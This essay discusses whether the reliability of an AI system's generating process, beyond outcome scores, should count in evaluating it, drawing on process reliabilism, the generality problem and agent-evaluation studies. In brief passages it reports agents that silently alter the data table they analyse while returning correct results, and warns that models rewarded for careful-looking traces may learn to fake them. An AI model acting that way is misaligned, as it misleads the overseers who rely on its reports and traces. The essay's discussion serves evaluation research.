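# Should the reliability of the process behind an AI system's behaviour count in evaluating it?

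## The question, and three things a process can be

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how well it does what people want, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Most scores are *outcome metrics*, which depend only on whether the final answer or final state of affairs is correct. The *generating process* is whatever produces the system's behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether an evaluator who already knows the outcomes should also count the reliability of that process, meaning its tendency to produce correct or acceptable results over a stated range of cases.

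Suppose three systems take the same test of 100 yes/no questions and each gets 90 right. System A can solve 90 of the questions and always gets those right, but it always gets the other ten wrong. System B has a 0.9 chance of getting each question right on each attempt, so it averages 90 and might well score 87 or 93 on a second sitting. System C answers without trying to solve the questions, using a cue such as question length that happens to match the right answer in 90 of the 100 cases.

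Should an evaluator rate them alike? They are equally good if only this one sitting matters, but most people who test a system mean to use it afterwards, and then the differences matter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for separating A from B. Developers can identify a fixed set of tasks that a system fails and put guardrails around it, but they can't do this when the failures change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues think a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

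B has a compensating advantage if its errors on separate attempts are independent, because a user can then ask it each question five times, take the majority answer, and expect about 99 right. Asking A five times produces the same ten mistakes. C also repeats its mistakes, so a rerun can't distinguish it from A. The difference shows only when the questions change and the cue no longer predicts the answer. Which of the three is best depends on the use, but a rating that scores them equally omits information most users would want.

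### Models, agents and benchmarks

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that sets them. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, uses the example of a spam filter. Developers collect correctly labelled emails, use some of them (the training set) to pick a function that labels well, and keep the rest (the test set) to estimate how accurate that function will be on new emails. The estimate is good only if nobody looks at the test set while choosing the function, and only for future emails similar to those collected.

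Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. They first train the model on a vast body of text to predict the next fragment from the fragments before it. They then refine it with worked examples, or with rewards for answers that people or automatic checkers approve. Developers increasingly look to this later stage, called post-training, for improvement, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name.

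The finished model generates its answer one fragment at a time, usually choosing each fragment partly at random. Some models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps form a *trace*, a written record of reasoning or actions.

An agent is a model running in a loop. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the user makes a request and the software then repeatedly calls the model and various tools (a web browser, a code interpreter), without further help, until it returns a result. Each call is a step, and the whole sequence is a trajectory. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts the surrounding software, called the harness, as part of what an evaluator tests, since a restrictive harness can hold back a capable model. The same paper distinguishes an agent's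 closing message, such as "I have booked the flight", from the outcome, which is whether a booking exists.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, models fix bugs in real software. Its scoring rule is an outcome metric. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a fix counts if it passes the tests, even if the agent didn't debug the way the developer instructed.

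### Steps, computation, history

An AI system's "process" can mean the steps of a single run, the computation inside the model, or the training that produced the model. These are easy to confuse, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

The steps are the easiest to see. Gritta and colleagues gave agents a research question about Formula 1 (how many points did drivers over 28 score in a certain race?) and checked each trajectory against a list of twelve things the agent should have done. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got the answer right but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance, because it added up the points itself when the protocol required a code interpreter. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. This was one of only twenty tasks in the study, and another language model did the marking, so the exact scores should be given little weight.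 They still show that an agent can reach the right answer without following the procedure fully, and can follow it closely and still be wrong.

*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) describes a worse problem than a skipped calculator, in which an agent returns the correct result but undermines the analysis by silently altering the data table it was working on.

The computation inside the model is harder to inspect. In a case that Grote and colleagues retell, a classifier for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the background of the photograph. It was a real-life System C. It left no record of steps, and the fault lay in the arithmetic between the picture and the label. Language models do leave reasoning traces, but Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, describe these as a partial and unreliable record of what produced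 the answer. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses, concludes that any requirement on process should rest on things an observer can check, such as tool calls or retrieved documents, and never on reasoning that nobody recorded.

A process can also be a system's causal history, meaning the data, training and selection that led it to behave as it does. C presumably learned its habit of following a cue from training data in which the cue and the answer went together. An evaluator may also want to know the history because a model that met the test questions during training may only be recalling the answers. Grote and colleagues wonder whether anyone can still test a model on unseen data once its developers have trained it on virtually the whole internet.

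We rely a good deal on people's history when we judge what they say, though we hardly notice it. Konigsberg (2026) observes in *Beyond Behavior* that when somebody reports being in pain, we go by the words and also by what we know about nervous systems, bodies and childhoods. A machine that produces the same words lacks that background.

These levels can vary separately. Two copies of one language model have the same history and the same internal workings, but they may still take different steps on the same task because generating text involves chance. System B could easily be such a model.

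### An answer, a system or a claim

It also matters whether the evaluator is judging one output or a whole system. A doctor with a diagnosis from a model wants to know whether to act on it. Often she has no independent way to check it, so she has to rely mostly on the reliability of whatever produced it. (*Beyond transparency* (2025), a philosophical defence of trusting opaque algorithms, takes reliability to be a propensity to produce true outputs, not just a track record.) A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model for next year's patients is judging the system over a range of cases that it can only partly foresee.

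An evaluation may instead test a developer's claim, for instance that a model can reason. Konigsberg complains that technical reports move from a benchmark score to words like "reasoning" and "understanding" without any investigation of how the model reached the score. The philosopher Ned Block's classic counterexample is a lookup table large enough to hold a suitable reply to every possible input. It would behave just like an intelligent speaker, but nobody would say that it was thinking. System C shows that ninety correct answers don't establish an ability to solve the questions.

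Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks can't close this gap, because they would still measure only behaviour. This seems right in principle but is probably too pessimistic in practice, since nobody could build Block's table, and new questions without the cue would soon expose C.

### Two readings of "should count"

Someone who says the process should count may mean that knowing the process helps predict outcomes nobody has seen yet. On this *evidential reading*, C's use of a cue counts against C because of what will happen when the cue fails. Grote and colleagues mention models that classify disease from annotations in the margins of medical images. Such a model may score well at the hospital that made the annotations, but an evaluator who knows that it relies on them has reason to expect errors elsewhere.

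It takes an experiment to find out whether a particular measure of process predicts anything. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, ran one in which agents wrote tests to expose known software bugs. It was immediately clear whether a test ran and failed on the faulty code. It was harder to see whether the test met a maintainer's needs, which were that it pass once the real repair was made, pass again when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, 208 met that standard.

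Other language models then read the records of 1,255 runs, without seeing the repair or the verdict, and graded the quality of the work. Yan and colleagues tested whether those grades improved predictions of the hidden result when the visible result and the cost of the run were already known. Grades from the four smaller judges produced no gain distinguishable from zero. Grades from the largest judge, Qwen3 32B, raised the AUC by 0.05. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure; random guessing gives 0.5.) Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its tests, could provide most of that gain.

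The models in this comparison were fairly small, came from one family, and all worked on one kind of task, so the effect may well be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the experiment is the right kind of test for the evidential reading, under which there is no reason to include a process score unless it predicts something that the outcome and the cost don't already predict.

On the *constitutive reading*, the process counts in itself, whatever it predicts. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, gives an example. When a customer disputes a bank transaction, the outcome checker looks for a filed dispute with the right details, and a separate process check assesses whether the agent gave the required disclosures first. Two agents can therefore leave identical entries in the bank's records even though only one gave the disclosures. On the constitutive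 reading, the other agent's omission is a fault even if it never causes harm.

One could reply that the disclosure is another outcome, which a more thorough checker would look for. That reply is fair in this case, and it shows that the line between process and outcome depends partly on what a metric's designers chose to record. It is less convincing when the complaint is about how a system arrived at what it did.

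Richardson and colleagues hold that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished product is only a trace of it. One of their examples is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models designed for those tasks. Yet it often still matches those choices when experimenters remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using what the instructions mean. Richardson and colleagues call this *weak equivalence*, a match in outputs without a match in process. They largely assume their view of intelligence, and a bank that only wants its disputes handled properly doesn't need to share it.

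The two readings are compatible. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May makes a constitutive claim when he says that a system that doesn't respond to the relevant reasons lacks competence. He and his co-authors also make an evidential claim, that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". If an evaluator ever found a better predictor of performance, only the constitutive reason for looking at the process would remain.

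### Evaluating, explaining and rewarding a process

Judging how good a process is differs from explaining how it works. Repeated testing is enough to show that System B is erratic, even if the tester has no idea why. Someone could also understand the husky classifier completely and still not know how reliable it is until they found out where the photographs would come from. It might do well in a region where the wolves live in snow and the huskies don't. Explanations can help an evaluator, but Grote and colleagues report that the leading explanation techniques sometimes disagree and can be wrong, so the explanations need checking too.

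Developers can also use a process score in training, by rewarding a model for good steps as well as good answers. Yan and colleagues found that most of their process scores had little value as measurements, but they add that process rewards do help when developers use them to train models or select among outputs. Using a score in training can also make it less useful for evaluation. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without repairing the underlying faults could create a false sense of security, and the same worry applies to traces. If developers reward a model for traces that look careful, it may learn to produce careful-looking traces, and an evaluator who reads them will learn less about how the model got its answers.

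## Reliability as a reason to trust an output

The doctor who cannot check a model's diagnosis has to fall back on the model's reliability. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, has a theory called process reliabilism, on which that reliability can be enough to justify her belief. Goldman (1979) proposed the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* as an account of human beliefs.

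Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using ideas, such as "good grounds", that need the same explanation. He considered several rules and found counterexamples to each. One rule counts a belief as justified if it could not be false. But a mathematical theorem is a necessary truth, so someone's belief in a complex theorem could not be false even if they reached it by utterly confused reasoning. Another rule counts a belief as justified if the believer is incapable of doubting it. By that rule, people too dazzled by the presidency to doubt Richard Nixon during Watergate would have been justified in believing him. Goldman thought these rules failed because they ignore what causes the belief.

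Goldman compared good causes of belief with bad ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. So he proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and he measured reliability by the proportion of the process's beliefs that are true. He left the required proportion vague, but course notes from Ankara University put it well above 0.5, though not necessarily as high as 1. On this view, the believer doesn't need to be able to defend the belief, or even to know that the process is reliable.

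The encyclopedia illustrates the theory with two bird-watchers who see a pink-spotted flycatcher and both name it correctly. The expert matches what he sees against his memory of the species, while the novice jumps to the name out of excitement. They would score equally on an outcome metric, but only the expert's belief is justified.

"The proportion of true beliefs" can mean the frequency of true beliefs among those a process actually produces, or its propensity to produce true beliefs, which also covers cases that could arise but never do. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each case has about a one in five chance of getting its first three right. If it does, and its owner then deletes it, its frequency of success will have been 100% although its propensity was 60%. Someone who tests a system in order to use it later wants to know its propensity, and the test results are evidence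 about it. Stating a propensity requires specifying which cases count, which depends on how one describes the process.

Goldman's theory is also historical. An inference justifies its conclusion only if the beliefs it started from were themselves justified, and that depends on the processes that produced those beliefs, back to processes such as perception that don't start from beliefs at all. Two people with the same thoughts at this moment can therefore differ in what they are justified in believing. (One might extend the idea to the training that shaped a model.)

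Reasoning starts from other beliefs, and even flawless deduction from false premises often leads to false conclusions. It is therefore fairer to judge a reasoning process by how often it yields truths when its inputs are true, which epistemologists call conditional reliability, than by its overall share of true conclusions. The same goes for a program that calculates drug doses from patients' weights. An evaluator should test the calculation on correct weights, because a nurse's typing error isn't the program's fault. But a doctor who acts on the dose needs both the weight and the calculation to be right. If the weights are right 95% of the time, and the program is right 99% of the time when they are, both are right in only about 94% of cases.

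### Whose belief?

When the process is a computer program, it isn't obvious whose belief the theory is about. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, answer that it is the user's. Their version, computational reliabilism, was written for computer simulations. If a person believes something about a simulation's results because a reliable simulation produced those results, the belief is justified. The program takes the place of eyesight or memory in Goldman's theory, so the theory applies whether or not a machine can have beliefs. This is convenient for language models, since Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, are sceptical that present ones have beliefs in the full sense.

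Durán and Formanek were responding to a problem the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. Large simulations are opaque to everyone because they have far more steps than any human could check. If users had to check every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Under reliabilism they don't have to, because a process can be reliable whether or not anyone has checked its steps.

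Reliability alone may not be enough to justify a belief. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his power. Norman correctly believes that the President is in New York, but BonJour thinks the belief is irrational. Someone who believes an accurate chatbot without any reason to think it accurate is in much the same position. Alvin Goldman, who argued that reliable processes justify beliefs, had added a condition for people who have evidence against a process they use. Their belief isn't justified if reasoning properly from that evidence would have led them to give it up. This condition doesn't explain why Norman's belief would be irrational, because he has no such evidence.

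Durán and Formanek therefore ask for more than Goldman did. A user may believe a result without checking the computation, but a researcher who considers a method of verification reliable has to give reasons. In their example, a simulation of residential segregation takes its starting positions from a random-number generator. If the generator doesn't produce random numbers, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Schmidt and Blatt describe the result as a hybrid, in which the reliability of the process justifies the belief but people also have to show that the process is reliable. The second requirement is the important one for evaluation, because an evaluator can't just assume that a system is reliable.

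### Indicators of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reasons to trust a program's output. Researchers can verify that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validate its results against measurements. They can check whether models with different structures give the same result, which is called robustness analysis. They can also look at how well similar methods have worked before, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation strong evidence, but expert knowledge alone rather weak evidence.

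In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and sorts a longer list of "reliability indicators" into three types. The first is technical performance. For example, researchers can validate a program that predicts the course of a disease by comparing its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, lacked such indicators. Its makers tested the software too little to catch the bugs that led to overdoses, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

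Durán's second type is scientific practice, meaning how well an algorithm incorporates the concepts and theories of its field. His main example of failure is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They reported an AUC of 0.954. (*Beyond transparency* takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but that doesn't follow, because AUC measures ranking.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. They concluded that they had found a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

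The test with random labels suggests that the two sets of photographs differed in some way that a network could learn, but it doesn't show that the difference had anything to do with crime. Durán objects that the network has no connection to criminology, psychology or law, and that high accuracy can't make up for this. A strict reliabilist might reply that the network is reliable if it sorts new faces correctly, even without a supporting theory. It seems more accurate to say that the network may be reliable about which set a photograph belongs to, which is a separate question from whether the person in it is a criminal. Background theory helps an evaluator see whether the test results support a claim about the sets or a claim about criminality.

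The third type of indicator is social, the debates and further tests through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's results. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible treatments, picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team using the system largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory work supported the drug for other patients. The debate established which patients doctors could rely on the algorithm's output for, even though the output itself stayed the same.

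None of these indicators requires anyone to follow the computation from input to output, and Durán concludes that justification doesn't depend on transparency. He adds that using a network's internal functions to justify the output they produced would be circular. The conclusion is plausible, but the circularity objection is too strong. The husky classifier's reliance on snow, for example, is a fact about its internal workings and a good reason to distrust it. Durán also compares algorithms to microscopes, which scientists trust partly because their makers used the laws of optics to build them. That reason for trust depends on knowing something about how the instrument works, though not every step. So a user doesn't need a full account of the computation, but partial knowledge of it is still evidence about reliability.

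The theory's more important gap in practice is that it offers no general way to weigh the indicators against each other or to decide between them when they conflict, as Durán acknowledges. An evaluator can use his list to see what evidence is missing, but can't work out a verdict from it.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys thinks reliabilism fails for another reason. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports his objection from a 2020 talk. Suppose police use a face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect, and one day it picks out an innocent person. One error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys holds that an error may be so egregious that we should stop regarding the program as reliable. Serious errors, he says, "can undermine the belief that the agent truly knows what they are talking about". He gives no rule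 for telling which errors are serious enough, and Durán leaves that to the relevant community.

Durán illustrates the problem with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software tried to store a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format, which was too small. Engineers had taken the module from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. The software was reliable judging by its record of successes, but this is a problem mainly for the frequency reading. On the propensity reading, the software was reliable for Ariane 4 flights, the only ones its record covered, and presumably very unreliable for Ariane 5 flights.

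Durán's reply to Humphreys depends on whether the error is random or systematic. A random error may be what he calls epistemic bad luck, a freak result from a sound process. To find out which it is, users should run the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic; otherwise, they can keep treating the program as reliable.

Rerunning a system to check whether an error was bad luck works for a fault such as a stray hardware glitch, but not for a language model that chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in every thousand answers to the same question. A single rerun has a 99.9% chance of not repeating the error, so the error would nearly always look like bad luck, although it is part of the model's normal behaviour. Evaluators would need thousands of runs to measure how often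 it happens.

When errors are systematic, Durán looks for the indicator that failed. The indicator may have been adequate only under certain conditions. For example, a face recogniser tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks, and users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers fix the program. The indicator may also have been the wrong one from the start, as accuracy was for Wu and Zhang's network. Users must then switch to a better indicator once they know of one, even if this means giving up the belief.

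Sometimes nobody has thought of an indicator that turns out to be needed. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman as a drug user and "shopper" because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Durán would let the community of users and scientists debate such results and override the earlier rating in either direction. He wants doctors to check only critical outputs, such as an accusation of this kind.

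These rules give users a sensible way to respond to a bad error, usually by narrowing the claim about where the system is reliable. But they do little to address Humphreys's point about severity. A trivial mistake and a disastrous one lower a truth-ratio equally. Suppose one program errs once in 100 uses, causing 10 units of harm each time, and another errs once in 1,000 uses, causing 100,000. The second is right more often, but it causes an average of 100 units of harm per use, compared with 0.1 for the first. A hospital could reasonably refuse to use the second program and still agree that any single output is very likely true.

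On this reading, the objection shows that reliability isn't enough to make a system fit for use, and doesn't challenge the link between reliability and justified belief. But Humphreys's remark about whether the agent knows what it is talking about suggests another reading. Some errors are so gross that no competent process would make them, and a single one can be strong evidence that the earlier successes came about differently than people supposed. An evaluator should then re-examine those successes, even though the success rate has barely changed.

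### Users, stakes and institutions

Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think it evaluates the wrong process. The theory is about a person's belief, and a program's output becomes a belief only after somebody has interpreted it. They describe a rescue robot that helps police search places that may contain radioactive material. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that it is certainly a door, whereas one who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map can also be misread, because its designers made it for radiation from solid objects, and a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one operator and an unreliable one for another.

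A medical example that Durán retells in *Beyond transparency* supports their case. Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but the care that patients in the data received had varied with their medical background. A doctor could take the accurate prediction to mean that an asthmatic patient would do well with ordinary care, which could be a false and dangerous belief.

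An evaluator may therefore need to test people and machine together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the human-AI team as the process. A common goal for such teams is complementarity, which a team achieves when it makes fewer or smaller errors than either the person or the system does alone. Ferrario and colleagues point out that this standard is low if both are poor. If a doctor is right 60% of the time and a system 62% of the time, a team that is right 65% of the time would meet it. They also note that nobody can observe complementarity while making a decision, since measuring it requires the correct answers. They recommend treating a team's record of complementarity as one indicator of reliability among others, which a patient or regulator could use to decide whether to accept the team's conclusions.

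Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism doesn't say how much reliability is enough. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, and borrow a well-known example about a bank. On Friday you see a queue at your bank, remember that it opens on Saturdays, and decide to deposit your cheque the next day. If being wrong would cost you a small fine, it seems natural to say that you know the bank will be open. If being wrong would be disastrous, you apparently ought to check first. Philosophers call the view that stakes can affect knowledge or justification in this way pragmatic encroachment.

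Others reject this view and hold that the stakes change only how much evidence a person should want before acting. An evaluator needn't take sides. On either view, a single verdict of "reliable" is of limited use, because the police officer with the radiation map and somebody identifying garden birds need different standards. Reporting the rates of false alarms and missed cases separately would be more useful, since users with different stakes could then apply their own thresholds.

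Few users could assess a system's reliability for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to test both the system and the training of its operators. Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a list of the main design choices and components, the problems the developers foresee, and what they have done about them. This is much less than full transparency, but it means that a responsible judgement of reliability can't rest entirely on evidence from outside the system.

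Grote and colleagues raise a more basic worry about the four sources in Durán and Formanek's version of computational reliabilism. Deep learning lacks the theory that would provide formal guarantees, so verification can offer less than it does for a conventional simulation. A history of success and the trust of experts count as evidence only where people already agree on how to use and judge a model, and machine learning is often introduced in fields without that agreement. Courts, for example, have no settled view of how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's estimate of risk. Grote and colleagues suggest that computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what it should provide, a better understanding of how far people should trust these models.

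The charge seems fair for new uses, but less so for fields such as weather forecasting, where people find out quickly and publicly whether a prediction was right. It also exposes a weakness in Durán's answer to the NarxCare case. He relies on doctors to catch what the indicators missed, but by his own account the error arose partly because doctors failed to check the patient's history. Expert acceptance is good evidence of reliability only if the experts would have noticed the errors. Grote and colleagues say a randomised trial, as for a new drug, would be the ideal way to find out whether a model helps clinicians make more reliable decisions. They warn, however, that trials of machine-learning models have their own methodological problems.

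## Which process is rated, and over which cases

Suppose a general-purpose model examines a scan at a hospital and reports a broken wrist. Somebody has checked 10,000 of the model's answers on all subjects, and 9,000 were right. Of the 1,000 answers to medical questions, 780 were right. Of the 200 about this hospital's scans, 190 were right. "This model" (a 90% success rate), "this model on medical questions" (78%) and "this model on this hospital's scans" (95%) are all true descriptions of the process that produced the report.

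The process can also be described more narrowly. The hospital has two scanning machines, and the model was right about 177 of 180 scans from the newer one (98%) but only 13 of 20 from the older one (65%). If this scan came from the older machine, the doctor should probably worry, though 20 scans are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The narrowest description covers only this answer, so the success rate is either 100% or 0%, and the doctor can't tell which without finding out whether the wrist is broken.

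Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such descriptions the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, press it against process reliabilism. They imagine Smith looking out of a window and recognising a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate of their own. Only a repeatable type of process can have one, and these events belong to countless types. Smith is using her eyes, and she is judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. She is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly. (The obstruction is a pane of glass.)

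Conee and Feldman want a general rule that picks out the relevant type, gives sensible verdicts and doesn't covertly rely on another theory of justification. Without a rule, a reliabilist can first decide whether a belief is justified and then choose a type whose success rate fits that verdict. They compare this to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and then calling whatever features the winner had suitable. A company selling the model could similarly choose to advertise the 95% figure.

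### Rules for choosing a type

Under Juan Comesaña's rule, the relevant type of process is forming this belief on this evidence. If the doctor knows only what the model reported, her process is believing that a wrist is broken because this model says so, whichever machine took the scan. If she knows that the scan came from the older machine, her process is narrower and less reliable. This seems right about the doctor, since people with different information can be justified to different degrees in trusting the same output. The rule is less helpful for rating the model, which is the same in both cases. *Solving the Current Generality Problem* also objects that the rule makes types too specific. If the doctor's evidence includes every detail of the scan, nobody else may ever have had the same evidence, and the type again covers only one case.

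James Beebe begins with processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in the same kind of cognitive system. He then divides them by every statistically relevant factor, meaning any factor that changes the probability of a correct answer. The relevant type is the broadest class that no such factor divides further. Under this rule, "this model on this hospital's scans" is too broad, because the model's accuracy depends heavily on which scanner produced the image. An engineer looking for a model's weak spots would work in much the same way.

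It is hard to know when to stop dividing cases into narrower classes. Blurred scans may have a lower rate of correct answers than sharp ones, and blurred scans of children a lower rate still. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) argues that Beebe's rule either gives no definite answer or keeps dividing until each class contains only correct answers or only wrong ones, in which case "reliable" would just mean "right".

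Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, borrows his types from cognitive psychology. Two processes are of the same type if they follow the same steps and share the same values of the variables that systematically affect processing. He calls the steps the algorithm. Looking up a product in a table, adding repeatedly and doing long multiplication are three algorithms for the same task. The variables, which he calls parameters, include attention, drunkenness and the quality of the light. (Machine-learning researchers use "parameters" for a network's adjustable numbers, which is a different idea.)

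A typical network performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every input, so at that level a scan and a photograph of a cat go through the same algorithm. Lyons's parameters might include the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, or the contrast of the image, but not the hospital's name. A higher level of description could give a different result. Lyons cites the widely held view that people can read a word aloud in two ways, by recognising it whole or by converting its letters to sounds. If a model recalled the answer to one sum and calculated the answer to another, his rule might well treat these as separate types of process. To apply the rule this way, an evaluator would have to find out what happens inside the network.

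People may already agree on the type without a rule. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, draws on psychological research finding that people tend to think of a kitchen chair as a chair, rather than as furniture or a kitchen chair. "Chair" is the broadest of these categories that still tells you something useful, such as that you can sit on it. Olsson expects similar agreement about processes, so that most people would describe someone in Smith's position as simply seeing a tree. He proposed showing two groups film clips of people forming beliefs, and asking one group whether each belief was justified and the other whether the person had acquired it reliably. Matching answers would support reliabilism. When Martin Jönsson later tested how people describe such processes, they used verbs like "seeing", "hearing" and "speculating" and seldom mentioned particular conditions.

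Most people would probably say that the doctor believes the wrist is broken because the AI said so. On that description, the process is the whole model, which has a success rate of 90%. But 9,000 of the 10,000 answers used to calculate that rate have nothing to do with medicine. People can agree on a description that doesn't help with the decision at hand, so Olsson's proposal may explain how we ordinarily talk about justification without showing an evaluator what to measure.

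### A problem for everyone

No answer to the generality problem is generally accepted, and Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for one "worse than bleak". Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, replies that if they are right, every plausible theory of justification fails, including theirs. He describes Sandra, a doctor who must judge whether a heart-attack patient is likely to die within 30 days. She uses a decision tree with three questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm, because she knows it is more reliable than doctors' own judgement. Her conclusion is surely justified, and any theory of justification should be able to account for that. But her reasoning also belongs to countless other types, so every theory has to explain why the tree's success rate is the one that matters.

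Deliberately choosing a reliable type of process isn't enough. Bishop's other character, Paula, spends from noon until 4:55 doing a few thousand simple sums, and the next five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five were true. She is right about that, but nobody would accept it as a defence of her optimism.

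Bishop's argument means that an evaluator can't avoid the problem by rejecting reliabilism, because anyone who trusts a model because of its success rate has to say why that rate applies. The argument doesn't solve the problem for reliabilists, though. Paula's mistake is also easy to make with a benchmark. A model that gets 950 easy questions right and 50 hard ones wrong scores 95% on the test, but that score is no reason to trust its answer to a hard question.

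Statisticians call a closely related difficulty the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with Charles Shonubi, whom officials caught at a New York airport in 1991 carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. Multiplying the last amount by eight gives about 3.4 kilograms, but the judgment based on that estimate was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". A new estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Critics asked why the class should be Nigerian smugglers at that airport rather than all smugglers there or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so toll collectors there were another class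 he belonged to.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. Wesley Salmon added that a class should be divided only by features that change the prediction. Their advice rules out the toll collectors but doesn't always pick out one class. The 20 scans from the older machine are a narrower class than all 200 but give a much less precise estimate. And if the patient is a child, the doctor could look at scans from the older machine or at scans of children, and neither class contains the other.

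Buchholz argues that some deep neural networks can avoid this trade-off when they make predictions, because they can use a very large number of features without merely memorising their training data. This may well make a network more accurate, but somebody rating it still has to decide which of its predictions to count.

### Counting only nearby cases

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman keeps the type of process broad but narrows the range of cases. He begins with a user who can't see a picture and believes whatever an image classifier reports about it. If every possible picture counts, almost any classifier is unreliable, because most arrangements of pixels are meaningless and few classifiers can answer "I don't know". Small changes to a photograph of a yellow bus have also made a classifier label it an ostrich.

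Realistic pictures cause errors too. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier on images of vehicles in different positions. It classified the typical ones perfectly but mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned school bus for a snowplough. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses. The 2019 figure is weak evidence of how often current models fail. It also doesn't mean that the classifier would have been wrong about 97% of the vehicles on a road, since most of them are upright.

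Buijsman next assumes that users can be justified in relying on such a system for the pictures it handles well, which requires that its errors on other possible pictures not count against them. Someone might object that these users have a narrower process, such as believing the classifier about upright vehicles. Buijsman replies that the rules for choosing process types don't pick out that narrower process. The user and the network both do the same thing when the bus is upside down, so typing processes by evidence, algorithm or ordinary description groups all the pictures together. Beebe's rule separates them but gives no good point at which to stop dividing types. Buijsman concludes that reliability depends on a local range of cases within the broad type.

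A critic could reject the premise and say that somebody isn't justified in believing the classifier about an upright bus if they would believe it just as readily about an overturned one. That standard seems too strict, because most of us would also trust our eyes in some conditions where they would mislead us.

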